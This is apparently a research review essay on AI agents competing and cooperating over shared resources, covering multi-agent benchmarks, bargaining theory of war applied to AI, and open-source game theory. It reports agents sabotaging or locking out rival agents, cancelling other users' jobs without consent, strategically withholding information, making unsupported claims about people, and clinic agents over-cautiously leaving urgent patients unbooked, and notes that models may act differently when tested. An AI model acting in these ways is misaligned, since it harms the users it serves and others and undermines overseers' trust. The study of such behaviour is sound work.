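It is less clear how much of the trouble came from the agents' different goals and how much from their not knowing about each other, because Anthropic does not describe a comparison in which all three had the same target language. Even with the same goal, agents that didn't know about each other and kept overwriting the same files would probably get in each other's way, and might also suspect sabotage. In a different experiment, Anthropic had large groups of agents build a fantasy game together. Those agents knew about each other and shared a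 forum. The older models left many conflicting changes unmerged, but Anthropic does not mention sabotage. This suggests that a shared goal or knowing about the other agents in advance helps, but it doesn't show which.

The agents also read their instructions very literally. Anyone who asks for a Rust backend presumably also wants a working service, and would not want colleagues locked out of their accounts to get Rust. If the agents had given weight to these unstated wishes, their goals would have conflicted much less. Suppose a working service in any language is worth 10 to each user, and the preferred language is worth 1 more. An agent that wins gets 11, one that concedes gets 10, and one that fights and fails, leaving the service down, gets 0. An agent that values both the service and the language should therefore fight only if it is more than 91% sure of winning (10 divided by 11). But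 an agent that cares only about the language gets 0 from conceding, so it should fight however poor its chances.

How far two agents' goals conflict therefore depends partly on how much of its user's intention each agent considers. Relatedly, Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

### One agent for each user

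Most everyday disputes are less stark than this one. When people's agents share a budget or a calendar, somebody can usually wait or take a little less. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied whether agents find such compromises. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, in a November 2026 post about the same research, mention products that already put agents in this position, including a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order.

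The researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and tested up to five models in each: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. In every scenario, several users had requests that one shared resource could not fully satisfy. The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. Current models could easily handle each request by itself, so a poor result was likely to be a failure of coordination.

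Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. The table shows results from three of them for the two Claude models, with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows give percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic row gives the percentage of cases the agents handled successfully.

| What the users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
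|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A software release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

#### The shared budget

In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was only 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs would provide evidence for an executive decision on Monday. Viktor had ten runs for a paper, and the later ones were less useful than the first few. Omar had 40 routine checks and could skip some of them. Rosa had a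 large build that could wait until Friday.

These differences make a good compromise possible, much as different values did for compute and storage. Nadia's jobs need 72 million tokens and five of Viktor's need about 27 million, so they just fit. Omar and Rosa get nothing that night, but neither loses much.

All the jobs start automatically, and at their planned speeds they would together use up the budget in a little over five hours. Nearly all of them need fifteen hours to finish, so if every agent leaves its own user's jobs running, almost nothing gets done. Even if Omar's and Rosa's agents withdrew all their jobs, Nadia's and Viktor's jobs would still run out of tokens after about twelve hours with none finished. At least three of the four agents have to give something up early.

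Teams that could not exchange messages mostly failed to do this, reaching 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but larger teams tended to stall. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower, and lower scores were associated with more spending on jobs that never finished.

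The environment let any agent cancel or shrink any job, and some agents interfered with other users' jobs this way without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. The exact counts are uncertain because a language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. Canceling Omar's routine checks, for example, harms Omar but may reduce waste by freeing tokens that would otherwise go to jobs that never finish.

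The most effective remedy was a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. This doesn't show that a team with a lead is better than a single agent, because their instructions differed. Every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator had instructions to do its best for everyone.

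#### The release deadline

The second environment had only three scenarios. Four users each wanted a fix added to a shared codebase before a deadline, but the machines that tested the fixes could not test them all in time. The teams did fairly well here, and most of their shortfall seems to have come from working in the wrong order. Among pairs of fixes that a team added, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order and 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

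Teams of either Claude model reached 97% of the best value when they had a lead, a shared priority list and an early decision to drop the last fix, though this result comes from only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well with just the priority list and no lead. Sonnet 5 teams also needed to be told to drop the last fix.

#### The clinic

In the third environment, urgent patients called a clinic that had no free appointments. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent had to move a routine patient to another slot and tell that patient about the change. Each episode involved 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. In half of the scenarios, a patient's agent learned everything about the case in one call, and in the rest it learned the facts over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative.

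Scattering the facts hurt the teams most. GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases when the facts were together and 56.9% when they were scattered, while the coordinator succeeded in 96.8% and 92.6%. In 80% of the scattered cases where an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, the patient did not get an urgent appointment even though some agent had all the facts by the end.

The agents were often reluctant to move existing appointments. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day and left the routine appointments alone. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. This reluctance left urgent patients without care that the clinic could have provided, though avoiding disruption to others would have been the more cooperative choice in the disk-space example from *ClashBench*.

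Letting the agents message each other did not help most models, perhaps because all of them could already read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). Firmer instructions worked much better. The researchers told every agent in the team to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from any caller and to complete the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both of the higher rates are above the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not have these instructions.

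#### Group orders and bookings

In the fourth environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people had assistants arrange a shared meal, restaurant reservation or trip. One person in each group had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, paying more so others could pay less, or eating early because of medication. The researchers checked whether the final order or booking respected that request.

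The main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but it had the message in view when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. It honored the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the message was in view, and in 19% to 36% when it was not. Agents also edited the order against the requester's wishes in 65% to 77% of episodes, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude episodes, a language model judge found that an agent had made an unsupported claim about someone. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that the edits or the unsupported claims caused the teams' poor results.

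Episodes in which Claude teams had failed were rerun to test remedies. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded 45.5% of the time for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5, so luck played a large part. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference (47.4% and 29.4%). Preventing an agent from ordering until it had read its messages raised success to 73.1% and 62.3%. A lead helped with the computing budget because someone had to set priorities, but a lead that has not read its messages will get the order wrong just as other agents do.

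Paliskara and colleagues are releasing the budget, clinic and personal assistant environments as MAMUBench, a benchmark with 74 scenarios. Running it uses a lot of tokens, about 3.4 billion for one pass through the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents.

### How much different goals explain

In *Worse Together*, some agents took tokens from another user's job, which could count as fighting over resources. But comparing the teams with the coordinator does not isolate the effect of serving different users, because the coordinator also saw every request at once and never had to wait for a message or work out whether another agent was handling a problem.

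The remedies suggest that these other differences mattered a lot. Opus 5 agents with a priority list did about as well as a team with a lead, and budget teams improved even when their lead could not enforce its advice. A priority list would not help much if each agent insisted on putting its own user first, because following it requires one of them to give way. A rule about reading messages would also do little for agents that were determined to ignore each other's users. These agents therefore seem to have been quite willing to compromise once they knew what the compromise was. Much of what went wrong looks more like miscoordination than conflict, even though the users wanted different things.

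Teams with a common task also run into similar trouble, so agents can evidently fail in this way without having different users. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects, one of them a system for spotting sepsis, and on ten consulting proposals. The teams were worse at keeping the result safe. Their members checked for safety problems less often, and when a problem came up, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. These results resemble those from the shared budget, where most agents in large teams did nothing and a lead made a big difference, but the two sets are not directly comparable because Jones measured safety rather than the value of completed work.

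The agents in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, fought hard. Perhaps this was because only one language could win, while the users in *Worse Together* could nearly always share or wait. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment also started out unaware of each other, had far more control over the machine they shared, and mostly came from earlier generations of Claude. Any of these factors could explain why they fought more, and comparing the two studies doesn't show which did, because neither study varied how far the agents' goals were opposed.

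An experiment could do this with the compute and storage example. The models, tools and messages would stay the same, and only B's values would change, from 1 and 3 through 2 and 2 to 3 and 1. The most the two agents could gain by trading would fall from 10 points each to 4 and then to nothing. If sabotage became more common as the gains shrank, opposed goals would be a good explanation. If agents sabotaged each other just as often when both could have had 30 points, the cause would more likely be suspicion or a failure to communicate, and giving agents more compatible goals would not be enough to stop it.

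## How unequal power changes what agents can agree on

Rivals can usually gain from a bargain, but they sometimes fail to reach one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why this happens between states, and later writers on AI conflict have used his answer. For AI agents, a fight might mean stopping each other's programs, locking each other out of a machine or starting a price war. Fearon's reasoning applies to all of these as long as fighting causes losses and its outcome is uncertain.

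### The bargaining range

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of compute. If they fight, the stronger agent wins everything with probability 0.8, and each side loses 10 units whoever wins. The stronger agent expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a fight, and the weaker expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Any deal that gives the stronger agent between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting. These deals make up the bargaining range, which is 20 units wide because avoiding a fight saves 20 units for the agents to share.

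If A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c(A) and c(B) as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B). The position of the range depends on relative power and its width depends on the costs, so inequality alone does not cause fights. For example, if fighting costs each side 10% of the prize, the range is 40% to 60% for evenly matched agents and 70% to 90% when A has an 80% chance of winning.

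Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both agents prefer to fighting, and a taste for risk narrows it. Suppose each agent values an amount at its square root, so that it prefers a guaranteed 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Even if fighting wasted nothing, both agents would then prefer any deal that gave the stronger one between 64 and 96 to a fight.

The range of possible agreements depends on how each agent counts the costs of conflict. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because other people will bear the costs, but similar conflicts could be common among AI agents. An agent that gets credit only for finishing its own task may ignore damage to a shared machine or to somebody else's files. If neither agent counts any cost, and neither minds risk, the range shrinks to a single point at 80.

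Where the agents end up within the range depends on how they bargain. The stronger agent can demand almost 90 if it makes the final offer, but may get only just over 70 if the weaker agent makes it. Evenly matched agents have an obvious compromise at 50, but no point between 70 and 90 is as obvious. A weaker agent that habitually asks for half, as some models did in Affonso's bargaining games, would never get a deal.

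### When agreement looks like surrender

Now suppose the stronger agent wins with probability 0.98 and loses only 1 by fighting, while the weaker agent still loses 10. The weaker agent expects 2 − 10 = −8 from a fight, so it would rather take nothing than fight.

| Stronger agent's chance of winning | Cost of a fight (stronger, weaker) | Expected from a fight (stronger, weaker) | Stronger agent's share in a deal |
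|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (evenly matched) | 10, 10 | 40, 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 10, 10 | 70, 10 | 70 to 90 |
| 98% | 1, 10 | 97, −8 | 97 to 100 |

In the last case, the weaker agent can get at most 3 units. Whether such a deal counts as cooperation depends on what it is compared with. Both agents do better than they would in a fight, and no other division would help one without hurting the other, so there is no conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. But if neither agent had been able to attack, they might have split the compute equally. Compared with that split, the weaker agent has lost nearly all of its share because the stronger agent could attack, even though it never had to.

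It seems better to call this an agreement and keep "cooperation" for deals that leave both sides better off than they would be without the threat. The distinction matters to anyone monitoring a mixed group of agents, because the agents may not be fighting out of goodwill or because some completely dominate the rest. An observer would have to look at who gets what to tell which is the case.

When the imbalance is greater still, bargaining stops mattering. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. An agent that loses nothing by fighting has no reason to offer anything. Only its disposition, its instructions or an outside authority can restrain it.

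### Hidden strength

A deal may be impossible if the agents disagree about their odds of winning a fight. In the 80% case, suppose the weaker agent believes the odds are even. It expects 40 units from a fight, so it demands at least that much. The stronger agent knows the true odds and demands at least 70. These demands total 110, but there are only 100 units to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

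More generally, the bargaining range disappears when the agents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the combined cost of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. Here the combined cost is 0.2, so the limit is 1.2, and the estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 add up to 1.3. In the 98% case the combined cost is only 0.11, so a smaller mistake is enough to prevent a deal. If the weaker agent puts its chance at 15% when it is really 2%, it will demand at least 5, and the stronger agent will give up at most 3.

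Rational agents should realize that a disagreement like this means at least one of them is missing information, and they could both gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they often can't do so, because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength. A weak agent would get a much better deal if it convinced the other side that the odds were even, so the stronger agent has reason to ignore such claims, even when they are true.

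Proof of an advantage would be more convincing than a claim, but providing it can destroy the advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software has the same problem, because a rival that is shown the flaw can fix it.

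Even agents that agree about the odds can fight if one does not know how much the other has to lose. Suppose the weaker agent would lose either 10 or 2 by fighting, and the stronger agent cannot tell which. The weaker agent will accept 10 out of 100 in the first case but needs 18 in the second. The stronger agent can safely demand 82, or it can demand 90 and risk a fight, from which it expects 70. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that the weaker agent would lose 10, demanding 90 brings it 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85 on average, which is more than 82. It therefore demands 90, and a fight follows a quarter of the time. Asking the weaker agent would not help, because it would claim to have little to lose in either case.

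Goldstein expects failures of information to be especially likely between AI systems and people. An AI system's abilities are hard to measure, its workings are hard to interpret, and it may draw different conclusions than people would from the same evidence. The first two problems should also affect dealings between agents from different developers. Different reasoning may be less of a problem there, since the agents' models learned from much the same text.

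Misjudged strength explains why fights start better than it explains why they last, because fighting reveals who is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After the first few years, the two sides usually know each other's abilities and determination fairly well, so something else must keep them from settling.

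### Promises that an agent would later break

In a commitment problem, both agents know of a deal they prefer to fighting, but at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen when their relative power is changing.

Suppose the agents now have 100 units to divide in each of two periods, and whoever wins a fight in the first period takes everything in both. One agent's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first period but will fall to 0.3 in the second, perhaps because its rival is about to get a better model. Each side still loses 10 units if they fight.

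If the declining agent fights now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, the rising agent can give it at most all 100 units in the first period. In the second period, the rising agent expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight and will not accept less, which leaves at most 40 for the declining agent. Waiting therefore gets the declining agent at most 140, so it attacks at once.

Both agents would prefer a different outcome to the early fight, from which the rising agent expects only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. The rising agent could promise to give up everything in the first period and 55 units in the second, which would leave it with 45 and the declining agent with 155. But in the second period, the rising agent could get at least 60 by breaking its promise. The declining agent knows this, so the promise is worthless, even though neither agent has false beliefs about the other.

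A smaller change in power would not cause a fight. If the declining agent's chance fell only to 0.45, it could get up to 55 in the second period without relying on a promise, and waiting would be worth up to 155. The rising agent may therefore gain by limiting its growth, if the other side can see that it has. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. Speed matters because the rising side can compensate the other only with what there is to share before the shift.

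An advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose the stronger agent wins with probability 0.95 if it attacks first, but only 0.65 if the weaker agent does. The stronger agent will hold back only if a deal gives it at least 95 − 10 = 85. The weaker agent wins with probability 0.35 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 35 − 10 = 25. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so no peaceful division is stable. Repeated interaction doesn't help if the loser of a surprise attack can't punish it later.

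Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have often caused wars by themselves, because European states lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Such advantages may be more common among software agents. An agent that revokes its rivals' access to a shared server may win immediately, as some did in Anthropic's backend experiment. Backups and a human who can restore access would reduce the advantage.

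A prize that the agents cannot divide also leads to a commitment problem, according to Powell. As with the tournaments in Anthropic's experiment, both sides may initially prefer a lottery to a fight, but the loser has no selfish reason to accept the result. If the stronger agent had an 80% chance of winning the lottery and lost, it would get nothing by conceding but would expect 70 from a fight.

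Powell also describes a case where keeping the peace uses up more resources than fighting. If there are again two periods, but the stronger agent's chance of winning stays at 0.8, it expects 150 from fighting at once and the weaker agent expects 30. A peaceful deal can therefore give the stronger agent at most 170. If it must spend 15 in each period to guard against an attack, even that deal is worth only 140 to it, so it would rather fight to eliminate the threat. Both agents would be better off if the weaker one could prove that it would never attack.

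### Agents that prefer to fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists the causes of wasteful fights between rational agents and argues that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

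The list includes private information and the inability to commit, and adds miscoordination, which Clifton also applies to agents with different goals. In the game of chicken, for example, both drivers may go straight because each thinks the other will probably swerve.

Some agents may also not see a fight as costly. A purely spiteful agent wants the other to do as badly as possible, and an unforgiving one would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything but its preferred deal. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions narrow the bargaining range and make every other problem worse. In the 80% case, if each agent subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the range shrinks from 70–90 to about 77–83. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, only an 80–20 split remains.

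An AI agent could become spiteful without anybody intending it. If developers keep whichever agents score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit by giving up some of its own score to reduce an opponent's by more. Clifton suggests removing that incentive from training, among other remedies.

### Programs that read each other

More capable agents might be able to avoid these problems in ways that states cannot. Clifton suggests that AGIs could give others copies of themselves to inspect, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If they could reveal private information and bind themselves to agreements, and make both conditional on what the other side did, a peaceful equilibrium would always be available to them.

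Conditional disclosure would have solved Japan's problem. An agent could reveal its secret advantage only after the other had committed not to use the information against it, and the two could then settle according to the true odds. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in isolation and report only what the agents need to reach a bargain.

Conditional commitment is easiest to see in open-source games, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The field began with a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the field's standard examples, including CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used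 earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

CliqueBot is brittle because it defects if the other program's code differs from its own by even one variable name. A more flexible program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Since it accepts only valid proofs, no program can exploit it.

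Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It implies that when a system can prove that a statement would be true if the system had a proof of it, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can establish this by reading the code, so a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the proof exists.

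Readable programs could also solve the problem of shifting power. The rising agent could submit a program that hands over 55 units in the second period if the declining agent has not attacked. The declining agent could read it, see that waiting is worth 155, and decide not to attack. This requires a guarantee that the program the rising agent shows is the one that will run in the second period.

Letting agents read each other's code adds peaceful equilibria but does not remove the hostile ones. For example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Transparency can be partial, as when an agent knows only which company built the other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when the more successful programs became more common over time.

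### Language models in open-source games

For a long time, programs were bad at understanding each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three didn't use it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and still 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with strategies that involved chance.

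An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support cooperation in a simple case. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each cooperates only if it judges that the other is a program of the same kind. If each judgment is right 88% of the time, each agent's expected payoff is about 2.87. An agent that always defects would get 1.48 on average against the same partner, which mistakes it for a conditional cooperator 12% of the time. Conditional cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever accuracy is above about 63%. But the strategies in the test were not designed to fool a reader, and deliberately misleading code would probably cause more errors.

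The researchers also had agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions. Some had to maximize their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some had permission to deceive. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player loses 2 points when the other player takes its coin. In each of ten stages, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

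The deceptive agents wrote programs that attempted more exploitation but did not do much better than their opponents. The other types exploited the honest agents, but only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

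These results are weaker evidence for conditional commitment than they first appear. The programs analyzed their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many came to resemble tit-for-tat, which works without reading code. Repetition may therefore have supported much of the cooperation. Because every agent used the same model, the experiment also could not show what happens when one agent understands code better than another.

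Glass tested a game in which one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other, the recipient, or takes them all, and the recipient can do nothing about it. Each strategy is a short text, and the dictator's decision can depend on what the recipient's text says. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out what the dictator would do. The best of the nine strategies shared with exactly those that would share in return. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last.

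Every strategy in this tournament was the dictator as often as it was the recipient, so a strong player had reason to care how others would treat it when it was weak. Glass also measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which the recipient gains about five times as much from sharing as the dictator loses. With these payoffs, sharing is worthwhile for a player that expects to be the weaker side in at least about one in six meetings, provided that others read its strategy correctly and share in return. An agent that is always the stronger side gains nothing from sharing, however well others can read its strategy. If each unit were worth the same as the last, two sharers would do no better overall than two takers.

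### What readable code leaves unsolved

A language-model agent's source code reveals little about what it will do, because most of its decisions come from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program. One agent could instead ask another to submit a short program that makes the decisions, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. That would help when the program controls the disputed resource, such as a payment or a server's access list, but much less if the agent could act outside the program. A copy of the agent could also be tested, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

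Clifton gives three further reasons why even AGIs might fail to use these methods. An agent could fall behind a rival while it spends time making itself easier to inspect. Agents may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or make binding commitments. And some agents may be so complex that others can only learn how willing they are to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of them. The second reason already fits current agents fairly well. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment could lock each other out of a server, but they began with no information about each other.

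Unequal ability makes inspection harder, which can hurt both sides. Suppose the stronger agent reads the weaker one perfectly, but the weaker agent's judgments are right only half the time. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the stronger agent gets 3 on average by always defecting against a weaker agent that is willing to return cooperation. If the stronger agent is honest, it averages only 1.5, because half the time the weaker agent fails to recognize its honesty and defects. Honesty is the better strategy only if the weaker agent is right more than five-sevenths of the time (about 71%). A weaker agent that understands this has no reason to trust what it reads. The stronger agent may therefore gain by submitting a program simple enough for the weaker agent to check.

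Better inspection and stronger commitments also do not prevent agents from making incompatible commitments. In the 80% case, suppose each agent commits to a demand before it learns what the other has done. The weaker agent can demand 20 rather than 10 at no risk, because a fight is also worth 10 to it. The stronger agent can demand 80, which the weaker one will certainly accept, or 90. Demanding 90 gives it a higher expected payoff if it thinks the chance that the weaker agent has committed to 20 is less than half. If both choose the higher demand, they fight, and the stronger agent expects 70 and the weaker one 10, when they could have had 80 and 20.

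An agent that visibly commits first can claim nearly the whole bargaining range, so each agent has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about the other. Clifton warns that making agents better at commitment could therefore cause more conflict.

Even cooperative agents can commit themselves to incompatible rules. In Glass's tournament, one strategy punished players that share with everyone, because they support exploiters, while another protected those players by punishing anyone who took from them. When the two met, each took everything from the other, although both shared with several of the remaining players.

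One remedy is for the agents to commit to a fallback, such as a further round of bargaining, in case their first demands clash. This only helps if both agents accept the same fallback, and they may disagree about that too. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers are better placed than their AI systems to coordinate on a solution, and that leaving the problem to the systems is not safe. The argument is plausible because developers can change how an agent bargains before it makes any commitments. But developers are also competitors, and each would prefer a common rule that favors its own agents.

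## Whether more capable agents cooperate more

Whether more capable agents cooperate more depends partly on whether "cooperate more" refers to skill or to willingness. Greater capability can improve skills such as reading another agent's code, judging its strength, working out what it needs, noticing that it is lying and finding a deal that suits both sides. But an agent can have these skills without being willing to use them for the benefit of others, just as a good con artist understands people very well and uses that understanding against them.

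An agent can become more skilled at cooperating without becoming more willing to cooperate. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that more capable models are better at working with others. There is much less evidence that they are more willing to, and some of the most capable models use their skill to get more for themselves.

### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all running the same model, played 20 rounds as workers at a fictional company. There were 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent started with a different set. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit. It kept a copy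 of whatever it sent, and a public directory showed which agents had each piece.

An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted and nothing for sending information. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish agent would have had no reason either to help or to refuse. The instructions told every agent to cooperate with the others and maximize the whole system's revenue, so an agent that followed them would always have helped.

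The best policy is to request every missing piece from everyone who has it, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes about two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks at a time should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while OpenAI's less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models tested, these results had a correlation of 0.16 with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models also all date from 2025. The result for o3 shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but the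 study cannot establish that ability and cooperation are unrelated in general.

#### Unwilling or incompetent

A group could score badly because its agents refused to share or because they forgot to ask. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to reply, so a low score suggested unwillingness. When software answered every request truthfully, the agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested incompetence. The table gives each result as a percentage of the ceiling.

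| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once software made its requests, so its main problem was asking. The main problem for o3 was replying, since it did nearly perfectly when software supplied the replies and very badly when its own agents had to. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions.

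Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence for that is mixed. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, though there is no obvious reason this would make an agent less willing to reply. Without automation, the number of truthful pieces it sent was about 95% of the number requested. With automated requests, it failed to submit about 39% of the tasks for which it already had every piece, a failure unrelated to withholding. Perhaps it could not keep up with so many requests.

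The researchers searched 8,807 of the agents' private notes for language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

So o3 seems to have withheld information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues conclude that such choices were strategic rather than the result of misunderstanding, but they could have been both strategic and mistaken. Another o3 note proposed waiting for replies before sending anything, to "retain what I need". An agent in this game loses nothing by sending, so o3 had apparently misunderstood or forgotten the rules. If mistakes like this caused much of the withholding, a more capable model might share more simply because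 it understood the situation better.

#### What helped

The researchers tried three remedies: spelling out the best policy in the prompt, paying agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they sent, and hiding the other agents' revenues along with some of the records agents normally saw. They conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack competence and that bonuses help models that lack willingness.

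The results for o3 fit this fairly well. The bonus raised its output from 34 tasks to 100, while explicit instructions raised it to 63. DeepSeek-R1, which had trouble with both halves of the exchange, gained more from instructions (94 to 166) than from the bonus (94 to 137). Neither change had much effect on the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Hiding revenues more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but only from 12 tasks to 25.

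GPT-5-mini does not fit this pattern. It looked unwilling in the automation test, yet instructions raised its output from 79 tasks to 157, more than the bonus did (137). This is possibly because the instructions included sending information to agents who requested it, and so addressed willingness as well as competence. An agent that does not infer from "maximize the system's revenue" that it should answer its colleagues may still answer them when told to directly. For someone running a team of agents, it may be easier to try both instructions and a bonus than to find out which problem the agents have.

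### Competing for a limited resource

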